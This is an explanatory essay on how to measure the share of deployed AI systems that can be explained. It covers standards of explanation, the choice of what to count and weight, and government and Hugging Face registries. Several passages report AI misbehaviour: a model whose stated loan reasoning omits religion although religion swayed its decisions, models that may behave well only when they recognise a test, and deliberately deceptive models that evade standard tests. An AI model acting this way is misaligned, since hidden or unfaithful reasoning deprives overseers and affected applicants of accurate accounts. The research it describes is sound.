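# What fraction of deployed AI systems can be explained?

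## What does it mean to explain an AI system?

The explained share of AI systems, or interpretability coverage, is the fraction of a stated set of AI systems that meets a stated standard of explanation. It has no generally accepted definition. The figure can be almost anything from 0% to 100%, depending on what the set includes and how good an explanation must be to count. Researchers also measure the explained share of a single system's decisions or of the parts inside a single model, and it is easy to mistake a figure about one model's parts for a statement about AI in general.

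### Models and deployed systems

A model is a trained mathematical object that turns inputs into outputs. It becomes part of a deployed system when an organisation puts it to a particular use. The OECD, an intergovernmental body whose definitions many AI laws and standards borrow, describes the model as a core component of the system, which leaves the boundary between them unclear. To find a clearer one, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They define the model narrowly as the trained numbers, or parameters, plus the architecture that specifies how to combine them. They define the system as one or more models together with an interface and the configuration that connects everything. Under these definitions, the system includes the standing instructions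 that a company places ahead of every customer's message and the database from which a chatbot looks up documents. The same model can therefore be part of many deployed systems that behave quite differently.

Some models are small enough to print on a page, but neural networks usually are not. A neural network consists of many simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds the results and passes on a transformed version of the sum. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's outputs fit the training objective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, says that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Developers design the training procedure, but nobody writes down what a given neuron should respond to.

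Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to continue a passage. Individual neurons in these networks are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that each appear to represent one concept.

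### One refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a model to assess loan applications, and the model rejects one. The applicant will want to know why, and researchers call an explanation of a single decision like this a local explanation. The bank's validation staff want to know how the model treats applicants in general, which requires a global explanation. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) says that developers and validators get more from global explanations, while the people who operate a system or live with its decisions get more from local ones. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) observes that local explanations also tend to come up when something has gone wrong for somebody.

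For a complex model, explaining a single decision is no substitute for explaining the model's overall behavior, or vice versa. Learning that one application was rejected because of low income doesn't show how the model handles a self-employed applicant with a high income, and a ranking of the inputs that matter most on average may misdescribe her case. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, asked for both kinds of explanation in its 2018 public challenge to researchers on loan defaults, according to *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018).

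How hard it is to explain a refusal to a loan applicant depends on the kind of model the bank uses. Some models are designed so that a person can follow the whole computation. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, describe a scorecard-like model that they built for the FICO challenge from about 10,000 real applications with 23 inputs each. One input is an external estimate of the applicant's creditworthiness. An estimate of 33 falls below every threshold on the card for that input, so the applicant gets 0.782, 0.748, 0.595 and 0.768 risk points. Subtracting a fixed 1.094 gives 1.799. The model combines these points with those from related inputs into a subtotal, then uses the subtotals to calculate the final risk. With the card, the applicant could work through the calculation behind her refusal by hand.

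If the bank uses a large neural network, there is no such card, and it has to rely on a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training without changing the model. Many of these explanations are feature attributions, which score each input's contribution to the output. FinRegLab, an American nonprofit that tests financial technology, describes two popular methods in *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023). LIME builds a simpler model to assess which inputs mattered most, and SHAP repeatedly leaves inputs out and records how the results change. There is currently little alternative to post hoc explanation for language models, and *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) classes most of the techniques people use on them as post hoc.

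Chen and colleagues distrust this whole approach for lending. In their example, a credit agency praises a consumer for using little credit but warns her that having fewer than five open accounts looks risky. Both remarks come from the same score, but without the underlying calculation she cannot tell whether to borrow more or less. That is a fair complaint, but the claim that a model is readable by design also needs checking, as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Their example is attention, the weights a language model gives to different words of its input. Some researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on whether they reflect the model's reasoning.

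Jacovi and Goldberg also insist on distinguishing faithful explanations from plausible ones, the distinction that causes the most trouble in practice. An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model actually computed, and plausible if people find it convincing. Suppose the bank's letter gives the applicant's debts as the reason for its decision, and her debts are high for her income. She may well accept that explanation, but she can't tell from the letter whether her debts caused the model's output.

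*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a language model's stated reasons can omit a factor that changed its decision. In the experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 acted as a loan officer on 2,500 synthetic applications, each in versions that differed only in what they disclosed about the applicant's religion. In one pair, a single sentence about religious affiliation changed the decision. In its chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. It did not give religion as a reason in either. On average, approval rates were only 3.7 percentage points higher for applicants from minority religions, and most refusals presumably had nothing to do with religion. But when the decision did change,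 the reasoning text cited religion only 12.4% of the time, so someone reading a single refusal could not have told whether religion had affected it.

### Five standards of explanation

An explanation standard is the test that an explanation must pass before the thing it explains counts towards the share. Five such tests cover most of what people mean when they call a system explainable. They run in rising order of how much somebody has to know about the model:

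1. Availability: somebody can produce some explanation of the output.
2. Usable reasons: the person affected gets reasons that she can act on.
3. Faithfulness: the explanation describes what the model actually computed.
4. Prediction: a person can use the explanation to predict what the model will do with new inputs.
5. Full mechanism: the explanation describes completely how the model turns inputs into outputs.

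Explanations are easy to obtain, since some post hoc methods will run on almost any model, good or bad. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for explanation methods, defines the explainability of a result as the capacity to construct an account of it for a given question and audience. It notes that this capacity does not guarantee that the account is faithful or that it benefits the user. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) goes further, arguing that nobody can deduce anything from the local post hoc explanations now in use unless the developer can vouch that the model's decision rule is simple or that the explanation is locally stable.

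Usable reasons require more than that, but they don't require a view inside the model. The £30,000 applicant is an example from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), in which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell propose telling her that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. The bank can work this out by changing the inputs and running the model again. Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or change the outcome next time, and they argue that none of these aims requires an account of the model's internal logic. Whether the reasons are usable depends on the person as well as the model, since an applicant may be able to raise her income but can't lower her age.

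Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody has the true explanation to compare with. FinRegLab, working with two Stanford professors, devised an indirect test for credit models. It built four underwriting models, ranging from a logistic regression with about forty inputs to a neural network with several hundred, and applied explanation tools from seven vendors along with several open-source ones. When a tool named certain inputs as important, the researchers changed those inputs and compared the effect on the prediction with the effect of changing randomly chosen inputs. The best tools passed comfortably. With the worst, predictions sometimes moved in unexpected directions, and the gap between good and bad tools was widest on complex models. No tool was best for every regulatory task. These results are in tension with the claim that local post hoc explanations carry no information, but they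 do not refute it, because they show only that particular tools passed tests on particular models and give no reason to trust an untested explanation.

Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that every explanation simplifies, so it will differ from the model on some inputs, and they call for measuring degrees of faithfulness. Counting faithful explanations therefore requires a cut-off as well as a test, and the tests differ. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that they check an explanation's claim against the model's scores on comparison inputs, but in different ways. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that conclusions can vary across tasks and models, and describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

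Prediction is closely related, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a view of it as a special case of faithfulness. It sits higher on the list because a true account of one refusal can be too narrow to forecast the next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure it directly. An observer, in their case another language model, guesses how the first model will answer a slightly altered question, once without seeing the first model's explanation of its original answer and once with it. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

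(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The score is the percentage by which the explanation reduces the observer's error rate, so a drop from 20% to 14% scores 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 altered questions, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. However, between 5% and 15% of explanations led every observer to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 justified letting four men die in a traffic dilemma by citing a principle of not intervening, but then intervened when the sexes were swapped.

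Those questions were mostly yes-or-no judgements on tables of facts about patients, employees and the like. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested the same idea on unusual behaviour and mistakes in response to open-ended prompts, and found that explanations from two ordinary language models did not help observers. Training the models to explain themselves helped weak observers and hurt strong ones, because the new explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. The two findings are compatible, because a model may meet the prediction standard for decisions like loan approvals and fail it for conversation. Any estimate of the share of systems that meet this standard therefore has to specify the inputs as well as the models.

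A full mechanism is easy to give for a scorecard, because the card itself is the mechanism. For a neural network, it would mean describing which internal parts carry which information and how they combine to produce the output. Feature attribution falls well short of this, as Barez and colleagues note, because it identifies the inputs that matter without showing how the network processes them. Researchers can test a proposed mechanism by ablation, which means switching off or replacing part of the network to see what changes. Even then, they may have found one real pathway and missed others that contribute to the same behaviour. Most current methods for tracing such pathways explain a single word or word fragment of output and are still hard to extend to behaviour that unfolds over a long text.

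An explanation can pass a harder test and still fail an easier one. For example, a complete description of a network with billions of weights would be useless to our applicant. Conversely, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this tool, even though its highlights would not show how the model reached its answers.

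### The share of systems and the share of one model

The share of systems that people can explain is a fraction of all deployed systems, whereas the share of one model that people can explain is a fraction of that model's neurons, features or pieces of behaviour. Suppose that ten lenders each deploy one system, and that nine of these are scorecards and one is a language model in which researchers understand 30% of the neurons. Under the full-mechanism standard, 90% of the systems pass. If all ten lenders switch to the language model, the share of systems that pass drops to zero, but researchers still understand 30% of the model's neurons. Under the usable-reasons standard, the share of systems that pass might well be 100% both before and after the switch, because a statement like the one about £45,000 requires no knowledge of neurons.

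Weighting the neuron figure by the number of systems would not solve this problem. A given refusal may depend largely on the 70% of neurons that nobody understands. A system's behaviour also depends partly on components outside the model, which even a perfect explanation of the model's neurons would leave out. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese court case over AlienChat, a chatbot application whose developers were convicted of producing obscene material. The court blamed the system's developer rather than the underlying model because it found that components added at the system level had elicited the behaviour.

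Regulators and firms need different figures. Regulators mostly need the share of systems that can be explained. In American lending, they expect firms to give rejected applicants the principal reasons, check for discrimination and show that a model is sound, all of which is harder with complex models. Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) note in *Transparent AI*, a white paper from Toronto's Vector Institute, that few regulations define a sufficient explanation, so a regulator would have to choose a standard before counting systems. Ramachandram and colleagues advise firms to sort their applications by risk and require explanations where the stakes are high. To do this, a firm needs to know how many of its high-stakes systems it can explain, and to whom.

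Safety researchers care more about how much of a single model can be explained. Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability but not that it lacks one, and that a model may behave well only because it recognises a test. The unexplained part of the network therefore matters most for safety, since it could contain a hidden capability. Barez and colleagues also concede that the field has largely not tested its assumption that understanding a model helps make it safer.

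## Which deployed systems should be counted?

Once somebody has chosen a standard of explanation, the explained share of a set of systems is a weighted average:

explained share = (sum of the weights of the systems that meet the standard) ÷ (sum of the weights of all systems in the set)

Giving every system a weight of 1 produces the percentage of systems that pass. If each system is instead weighted by the number of decisions it makes in a month, the result is the percentage of decisions that come from passing systems. This can differ from the percentage of decisions with a good explanation, because a system can pass overall and still produce a bad explanation for one applicant.

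Calculating the fraction is easy, but it first requires deciding which systems to include, what counts as one system, how to weight them, which standard to apply and what test score is good enough. Reasonable people can disagree about each of these choices, and the result is very sensitive to them.

### Ten invented systems

Suppose a financial company runs ten AI systems that together make 1,000,000 decisions a month. Four are scorecards, like the one for loans described earlier. Three are boosted-tree models, which add up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. A person can read any single tree but can't follow the whole sum. Two are image classifiers, which are neural networks that sort pictures into categories. The last is a customer-service chatbot, and each of its replies counts as a decision.

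| | Number | Decisions a month (each) | Decisions a month (total) | Readable by design | Attributions pass a faithfulness test | Some explanation can be produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecards | 4 | 10,000 | 40,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boosted-tree models | 3 | 50,000 | 150,000 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Image classifiers | 2 | 5,000 | 10,000 | No | No | Yes |
| Chatbot | 1 | 800,000 | 800,000 | No | No | Yes |
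| **Explained share of systems** | | | | 40% | 70% | 100% |
| **Explained share of decisions** | | | | 4% | 19% | 100% |

The company could put 70% in its annual report and a critic could reply with 4%, and both figures would be calculated correctly. Much of the gap comes from the chatbot, which makes 80% of the decisions. Under any standard the chatbot doesn't meet, at most 20% of decisions count as explained, even if the other nine systems all meet it.

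The 70% also depends on a pass mark, because faithfulness is a matter of degree. Suppose the test scores faithfulness from 0 to 1, the scorecards all get 1, and the three tree models get 0.92, 0.85 and 0.78. With a pass mark of 0.75, all three tree models pass, which gives the 70% and 19% in the table. Raising the mark to 0.8 lowers the shares to 60% and 14%, and raising it to 0.9 lowers them to 50% and 9%.

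Now suppose the company launches 90 more chatbots, all built on the same model as the first. It now has 100 systems, four of them readable by design, so the readable share of systems falls from 40% to 4%, even though the scorecards are unchanged and loan applicants are no worse off. The effect on the readable share of decisions depends on traffic. If the new chatbots take over some of the first one's 800,000 replies without adding to the total, the share stays at 4%. If each new chatbot adds another 800,000 replies, it falls to about 0.05%. If the company counts models instead, it still has ten, and the readable share remains 40%.

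### One chatbot or ninety-one?

The company now has either one chatbot system or 91, depending on how a system is defined. Sun and colleagues' definition, which includes the interface and configuration as well as the model, gives 91. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026), which argues that authorities should approve AI for particular uses, also treats each deployment in a domain as separate, and notes that a freely distributed model gives rise to many deployments.

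The right unit to count probably depends on the standard. Whether reasons are usable depends on the person who receives them, so it makes sense to assess each deployment separately. A full mechanism is mostly a fact about the model. Researchers who worked out the mechanism of the shared chatbot model would have done most of the work for all 91 chatbots, so counting each chatbot separately would exaggerate both the problem beforehand and the achievement afterward.

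Governments that keep lists of their own AI use different units. The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines the unit as a use case, meaning a specific scenario in which an agency develops, buys or uses AI for its work. For twenty common kinds of use, such as drafting documents or generating code, an agency may report the use once even if many of its offices do it. The British *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* uses "algorithmic tool" as its unit, a deliberately broad term for a product, application or device that addresses a specific problem using complex algorithms, and it defines a model separately.

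Dutch bodies sometimes merge algorithms before publishing them in the register. According to a parliamentary paper on the government's publications site, Officiële Bekendmakingen, the tax authority had identified 84 algorithms in the register's second category. It had dealt with 39 of them, combining some where appropriate, which produced 35 published entries. The sum of the American, British and Dutch totals would therefore not be a count of any one kind of thing.

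### Weights and stakes

If all systems are counted equally, a chatbot for a whole government department counts as much as a tool that three people use. In 2025, more than three quarters of the large American agencies reported deploying at least one major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, according to an OMB official quoted in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Such a chatbot may take up a single line in an agency's list.

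Weighting by decisions is difficult because a chatbot's decisions are hard to count. The table above treats every reply as one decision. If customers get eight replies per conversation on average and the company counts conversations instead, the chatbot makes 100,000 decisions a month, and the readable share rises from 4% to 13%. Weighting by users has a similar problem, because someone who asks a chatbot one question a year counts the same as someone who relies on it every day.

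None of these weights reflects the stakes of a decision, although a refused loan matters more than a chatbot's answer about opening hours. The crudest fix is to leave out low-stakes systems, which gives them a weight of zero. If the seven scorecards and tree models are the systems that decide on loans, and the company counts only those, the readable share becomes 57% of systems and 21% of decisions.

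Somebody then has to decide which systems are high-stakes, and the American experience suggests that this is difficult. Federal agencies must give more information about "high-impact" uses, where AI is the principal basis for a decision or action. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 445 of these, or 12.3% of the 2025 inventory. Valerie Wirtschafter, who did the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that the definition is extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, said it can be very hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis for a decision, since it often informs a person who then decides.

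Agencies also reclassify uses over time. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies moved out of the riskier category between 2024 and 2025, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. If the explained share covered only high-impact uses, it would depend on these judgements, and an agency could raise its own share by moving its most opaque systems out of that category.

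### The lists that exist

No census of deployed AI systems exists, so nobody knows the denominator of the formula for any country, let alone the world. Each existing list covers only one sector, one government or one website. The bank in the earlier loan example would have no reason to appear on any of them.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, keeps one of the more orderly lists. Its update of 4 September 2026 contained 1,614 entries, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). About three quarters of the devices are for radiology. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* counts 1,230 in radiology and 154 in cardiology, the next largest category.

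FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* states that its list is not comprehensive. Staff find devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in the public summaries of authorisation decisions or in the device's classification, so they can miss a device whose manufacturer described it in other words. The agency has also updated the list irregularly. Before July 2025, it had last done so in September 2024 (Lenz, 2025, *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*).

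An entry on this list shows that a company is allowed to sell the device, but not whether any hospital has bought it, how many patients it has assessed, or whether anyone can explain its outputs. Without data on use, a researcher relying on the list has to count every device equally. According to an FDA bulletin, the details in each entry include the submission number, the device and the company. The linked summaries leave out most of what a manufacturer may submit. The agency has said that it will explore ways to tag devices that contain large language models. Until it tags them, a researcher who wanted to separate out these devices, which are probably the hardest to explain, would have to go through the summaries one at a time.

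The American federal inventory is larger and messier. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that the 2025 edition, which OMB published in April 2026, lists 3,611 use cases, of which agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818. A count of systems in use would have to exclude the other half, which includes systems still in development and retired systems (roughly 9% of the total). The inventory also leaves out the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and most research uses.

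Changes in the inventory's size are a poor guide to changes in the government's use of AI. NASA reported 18 use cases in 2024 and 425 in 2025, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's actual use had not changed much. It had started reporting research and development uses that it had previously left out. Analysts also disagree about the overall growth. Brookings counts 41 reporting agencies and a 69% rise, while Global Government Forum counts 56 and a 105% rise. Their totals for 2025 are about the same, so they must have started from different totals for 2024.

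OMB lists every field that agencies may have to fill in, and none covers whether anyone can explain the system's output. The two closest fields apply only to deployed high-impact uses. They cover whether operators have enough training to interpret the output and act on it, and whether there is a process for people to appeal. An agency could truthfully answer yes to both even if nobody involved understands how the system works. Adding a field about explanation would be an obvious improvement, though it might not get many answers. According to Brookings, more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lack some of the risk information that OMB already requires.

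The European Union's database should be more informative, because it will include private companies. The EU's AI Act requires companies to register high-risk systems, in areas such as education, law enforcement and the management of workers, before deploying them. But the database does not exist yet. *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* (Henning, 2026) reports that the European Commission will set it up only in the second half of 2027. It adds that lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems but not a separate article on the duty to register, so companies may in theory have had to register since 2 August 2026.

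The postponed rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Under the deal described in The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*, providers must still register systems in high-risk areas even when they consider them exempt. Keeping this duty from the original Act should help make the database more complete.

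Older systems are a more serious gap. The Act is not retroactive. According to Laura Caroli, one of its former negotiators, a hiring system that a company puts on the market before December 2027 may stay outside the Act indefinitely unless somebody substantially alters it (quoted in Soares, 2026, *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*). But older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For years after it opens, the database could therefore be missing a good part of the high-risk systems in use. Under the Act as passed in 2024, providers must enter a short description of each system's inputs and operating logic. That would help somewhat in judging which systems are readable by design, but it would not show whether a person can get a faithful account of her own case.

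The British and Dutch governments already publish descriptions of this kind for their own algorithms. The British register had 125 records by spring 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's website. Reporting became mandatory in 2025 for central government departments and arm's-length bodies, which are public bodies that work at some distance from ministers. By the end of that year, the departments had published records for all the tools they had identified as in scope in March, excluding their associated bodies' tools.

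Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* describes two tiers in the British template, a plain-language summary for the public and a more detailed part for experts. Computer Weekly's *Latest list of AI in government decision-making published* reports that the records cover the underlying technology, training data, risk management and the role of staff. A patient reader could probably use these records to sort the 125 tools into those that are readable by design and those that are not, but could not check whether explanations of individual outputs are faithful, because a general description of how a tool works does not test any explanation.

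On 5 June 2026 the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 published descriptions from the Dutch public sector and 513 affiliated organisations. Only 41 of the descriptions were for high-risk AI systems, while 653 were for "impactful" algorithms and 757 for other algorithms. Many of the entries are not AI in the usual sense. One is a decision tree based on fixed rules, which helps the Dutch health inspectorate decide which new care providers to look at first. Another covers standard economic indicators of how concentrated a market is. Anyone can work through these by hand, so including them makes the share that can be explained higher than it would be if only machine-learning systems were counted.

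Participation in the register is uneven. Amsterdam has published 69 descriptions and Utrecht 45, while Maastricht and Zwolle had joined without publishing any and Gouda had not joined. Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico algoritmes* reported earlier that participation was voluntary and that some high-risk algorithms, including fraud detection algorithms, were missing. In December 2024, Open State Foundation's *Maar transparantie is wel mogelijk* estimated that Dutch authorities had published only 2% of their impactful algorithms after two years.

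The register has grown since then, but when the estimate was made, even if every published algorithm had met some standard of explanation, the explained share of all impactful algorithms could have been anywhere between 2% and 100%. To narrow that range, a researcher would need some reason to think that the published algorithms resemble the unpublished ones, and there is at least one reason to think they don't. The Directoraat-Generaal Digitalisering en Overheidsorganisatie (2025), the Dutch government's directorate for digitalisation, says that authorities may be unable to publish algorithms that select people for checks, or may have to leave out the risk indicators, because fraudsters could adapt their behaviour. Presumably the same authorities would be reluctant to tell a person exactly why the algorithm had selected her. If so, the register is missing some of the systems most likely to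 fail the usable-reasons standard, and a share calculated from it would be too high.

Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, has by far the longest list. Its *Models* page showed 2,977,069 models in June 2026. Visitors can filter them by task, software library, language, licence, size and other properties, but none of the filters relates to explanation. The page also lists models rather than systems, and most of the models have probably never been part of a deployed system. theCUBE Research reports that 85.6% have been downloaded fewer than 200 times in total, while 1.5% of the repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads. A fraction that counted every model equally would therefore mostly describe models that hardly anyone uses, while one weighted by downloads would depend almost entirely on about 44,000 repositories.

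Weighting by downloads would also give most of the weight to small models. Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). One small model that converts text into lists of numbers, mainly so that software can compare passages, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. Whether that model counted as explained would affect the explained share more than whether almost any famous chatbot model on Hugging Face did.

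The 91 chatbots in the invented example have real counterparts on a much larger scale. The Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research counts 151,448 models derived from Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, or about 5% of everything on the site. Many of their makers have compressed the original model or trained it further, so an explanation of the original may not apply to every derivative.

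*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses Hugging Face data to calculate the share of downloads that went to models with disclosed training data. That share fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. The explained share has the same form, but somebody would first have to test the models to calculate it. Developers already state on Hugging Face whether their training data is available.

A share weighted by downloads would still leave out much of the AI that people use every day. The AI Wire reports Hugging Face's caveat that its figures do not measure private deployments or use through APIs, which let other companies' software send requests to a model. The closed models behind ChatGPT and Claude cannot be downloaded from Hugging Face, so they would have a weight of zero.

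## Why is there no accepted definition of an explainable system?

Researchers have argued for at least ten years about what makes a system explainable, and even a complete list of deployed systems would not settle the question. A shared vocabulary would resolve much of the argument, but researchers would still disagree about what explanations are for, whether a network has a single true explanation, and whether anybody needs one.

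### Interpretable and explainable

Researchers disagree about whether "interpretable" and "explainable" mean the same thing. *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI*, a review of the field's terminology, cites six works that equate the two words and eight that separate them. Those who separate them don't all make the same distinction. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, use "explainability" for understanding why a system produced an output and "interpretability" for understanding how it works inside. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a survey of methods for brain imaging, treats interpretability as the extent to which a model makes sense to people, and notes that neither word has a formal definition.

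Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, depart furthest from ordinary usage. They start from four accounts of explanation in the philosophy of science. On the oldest, explaining an event means deducing it from at least one law and facts about the case. Replacing one law with twenty smaller ones that jointly imply it makes the deduction harder to follow, but the deduction is still valid. Erasmus and colleagues argue that the other three accounts don't limit how complex an explanation can be either. They conclude that neural networks of any size are as explainable as any other phenomenon, and that complexity reduces only how well people understand the explanation. They use "interpretation" to mean turning one explanation into a more understandable one.

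On this view, a full record of the network's arithmetic would presumably explain the refused loan, and the explainable share of AI systems would be 100%. A researcher who counts only explanations that people can follow might put the share near zero. The two sides disagree almost entirely about what "explained" means. Both accept that the record could exist and that no applicant could make sense of it, so they would agree on any figure published with its definition of "explained".

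### Several properties under one name

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that "interpretability" is the name of several different properties. He distinguishes three kinds of transparency:

- Simulatability: a person can work through the whole model in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure well enough to prove things about it, such as that it will arrive at a unique solution.

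Lipton puts post hoc explanations in a separate category.

A model can have one of these properties and lack another. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, and mathematicians can prove that its training converges. But nobody can work through one with ten thousand inputs, and if engineers built those inputs by combining and transforming the raw data, the weights may mean very little. Even weights on simple inputs can mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

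A decision tree can grow much faster than any one path through it. A tree with 20 yes-or-no questions on each path can have more than a million endpoints. A rejected applicant could follow the 20 questions on her own path in a few minutes, but the bank's validation staff would never get through the whole tree. Lipton concludes that no family of models is interpretable by nature, and that a compact neural network can be more transparent than an unwieldy list of rules.

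He is surely right about the word, and his argument should worry anyone who counts systems by type. The invented company's four scorecards counted as readable by design because they were short, and a scorecard with 5,000 rows should not count just because it is called a scorecard. A definition may still be possible for a particular purpose. For example, someone who wants to check a refusal by hand needs simulatability and can ignore proofs about training.

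Part of the problem is technical. Lipton reports that linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to match the accuracy of neural networks, whose inputs are usually raw or nearly so. A developer choosing between them may have to give up either meaningful inputs or provable guarantees about training, however "explainable" is defined.

### Experts, lay people and proxies

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, take a more practical approach. They define interpretability loosely, as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, and spend most of their effort on how to measure it. In their view, too much research relies on people knowing interpretability when they see it. They propose three levels of evaluation:

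1. Real people, real tasks. Doctors diagnose patients with the help of the explanations, and researchers measure whether they catch more errors. An important baseline is how much explanations from other humans help.
2. Real people, simplified tasks. Lay people see an explanation and an input, and try to predict the model's output. Or they see two explanations and pick the better one.
3. No people. Researchers use a measurable stand-in for quality, such as how few inputs a model uses.

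Evaluations further down the list are cheaper but less closely tied to what people need, so different evaluations can rank the same models differently. Suppose a hospital compares two models for pneumonia risk, one with five rules and one with fifteen. The five-rule model scores better on size, and lay people probably find its outputs easier to predict. But doctors might catch more errors with the fifteen-rule model, because it includes conditions they would expect to matter. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know to a smaller, more opaque one.

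How often that happens is an empirical question, which Doshi-Velez and Kim list among the field's open problems. They imagine a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns, and measured performance in the cells. With enough cells filled in, researchers could work out which cheap tests predict success on which real tasks. But each cell requires a study in a real application, so the table would be very expensive to build. Without something like it, a researcher who reports that a model has only five rules has shown that the model is small, but is assuming that small models help people.

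The right explanation also depends on who wants it and how much time they have. A doctor at a patient's bedside has to understand an explanation quickly, while a scientist looking for patterns in a large dataset may have days. A hospital ethicist may care mostly about whether the decisions are ethical. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, adds that kinds of interpretability differ both in the part of machine learning someone wants to explain and in the part they use to explain it. The same lending system could be explainable to the bank's validators but not to its customers, and a survey that asked only the bank would count it as explainable.

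The aims of explanation can also conflict for a single audience. Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* describes three that researchers pursue: completeness, fidelity to what the system does, and interpretability. Any readable account of a large network has to leave things out, and people with different purposes will reasonably disagree about how much it can leave out before it misleads.

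### Does anybody need the concept?

Krishnan, a philosopher, doubts that the search for a definition is worthwhile. As Erasmus and colleagues summarise her argument, people want interpretability because opaque systems cause problems, and trying to define it narrows the solutions to making networks more transparent, even though other solutions exist. Erasmus and colleagues find this compelling, but reply that it is no reason to stop defining the term, because people confuse it so badly with related terms. Their reply seems correct, but it would only justify clarifying the vocabulary and leaves open whether interpretability is worth measuring.

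There are good arguments for Krishnan's position. *Trust in AI* (2022) argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, and points out that people who bet on chess experts rely on past results without understanding how the experts think. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept that some systems need no explanation, either because mistakes have no serious consequences or because people have studied the problem thoroughly and tested the system in practice. Their examples include sorting letters by postcode and avoiding collisions between aircraft. The experiment on religion and loans also supports her position, because it exposed a bias without anyone looking inside the model.

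However, such tests detect only the problems they were designed to detect. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) makes this point about measures of bias and fairness, which always concern known attributes. A lender with data on sex can check for differences between men and women, but it won't find a bias that nobody anticipated.

A medical case that Lipton retells is harder for Krishnan to answer. Researchers trained a model to predict deaths from pneumonia, and it assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The prediction was accurate because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and fewer of them had died. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have treated those patients less aggressively and made the prediction false. Test data from the same hospitals would only have confirmed the pattern, but a doctor who could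 read the model would have noticed it.

Barez and colleagues give an example from AI safety in which researchers built language models with deceptive behaviour that standard tests fail to reveal, and other researchers detected it from the models' internal activity. Barez and colleagues expect such methods to remain indispensable in the near term. They treat the long-term need as an open question, because better training might one day prevent the failures that now require examining a model's internal activity.

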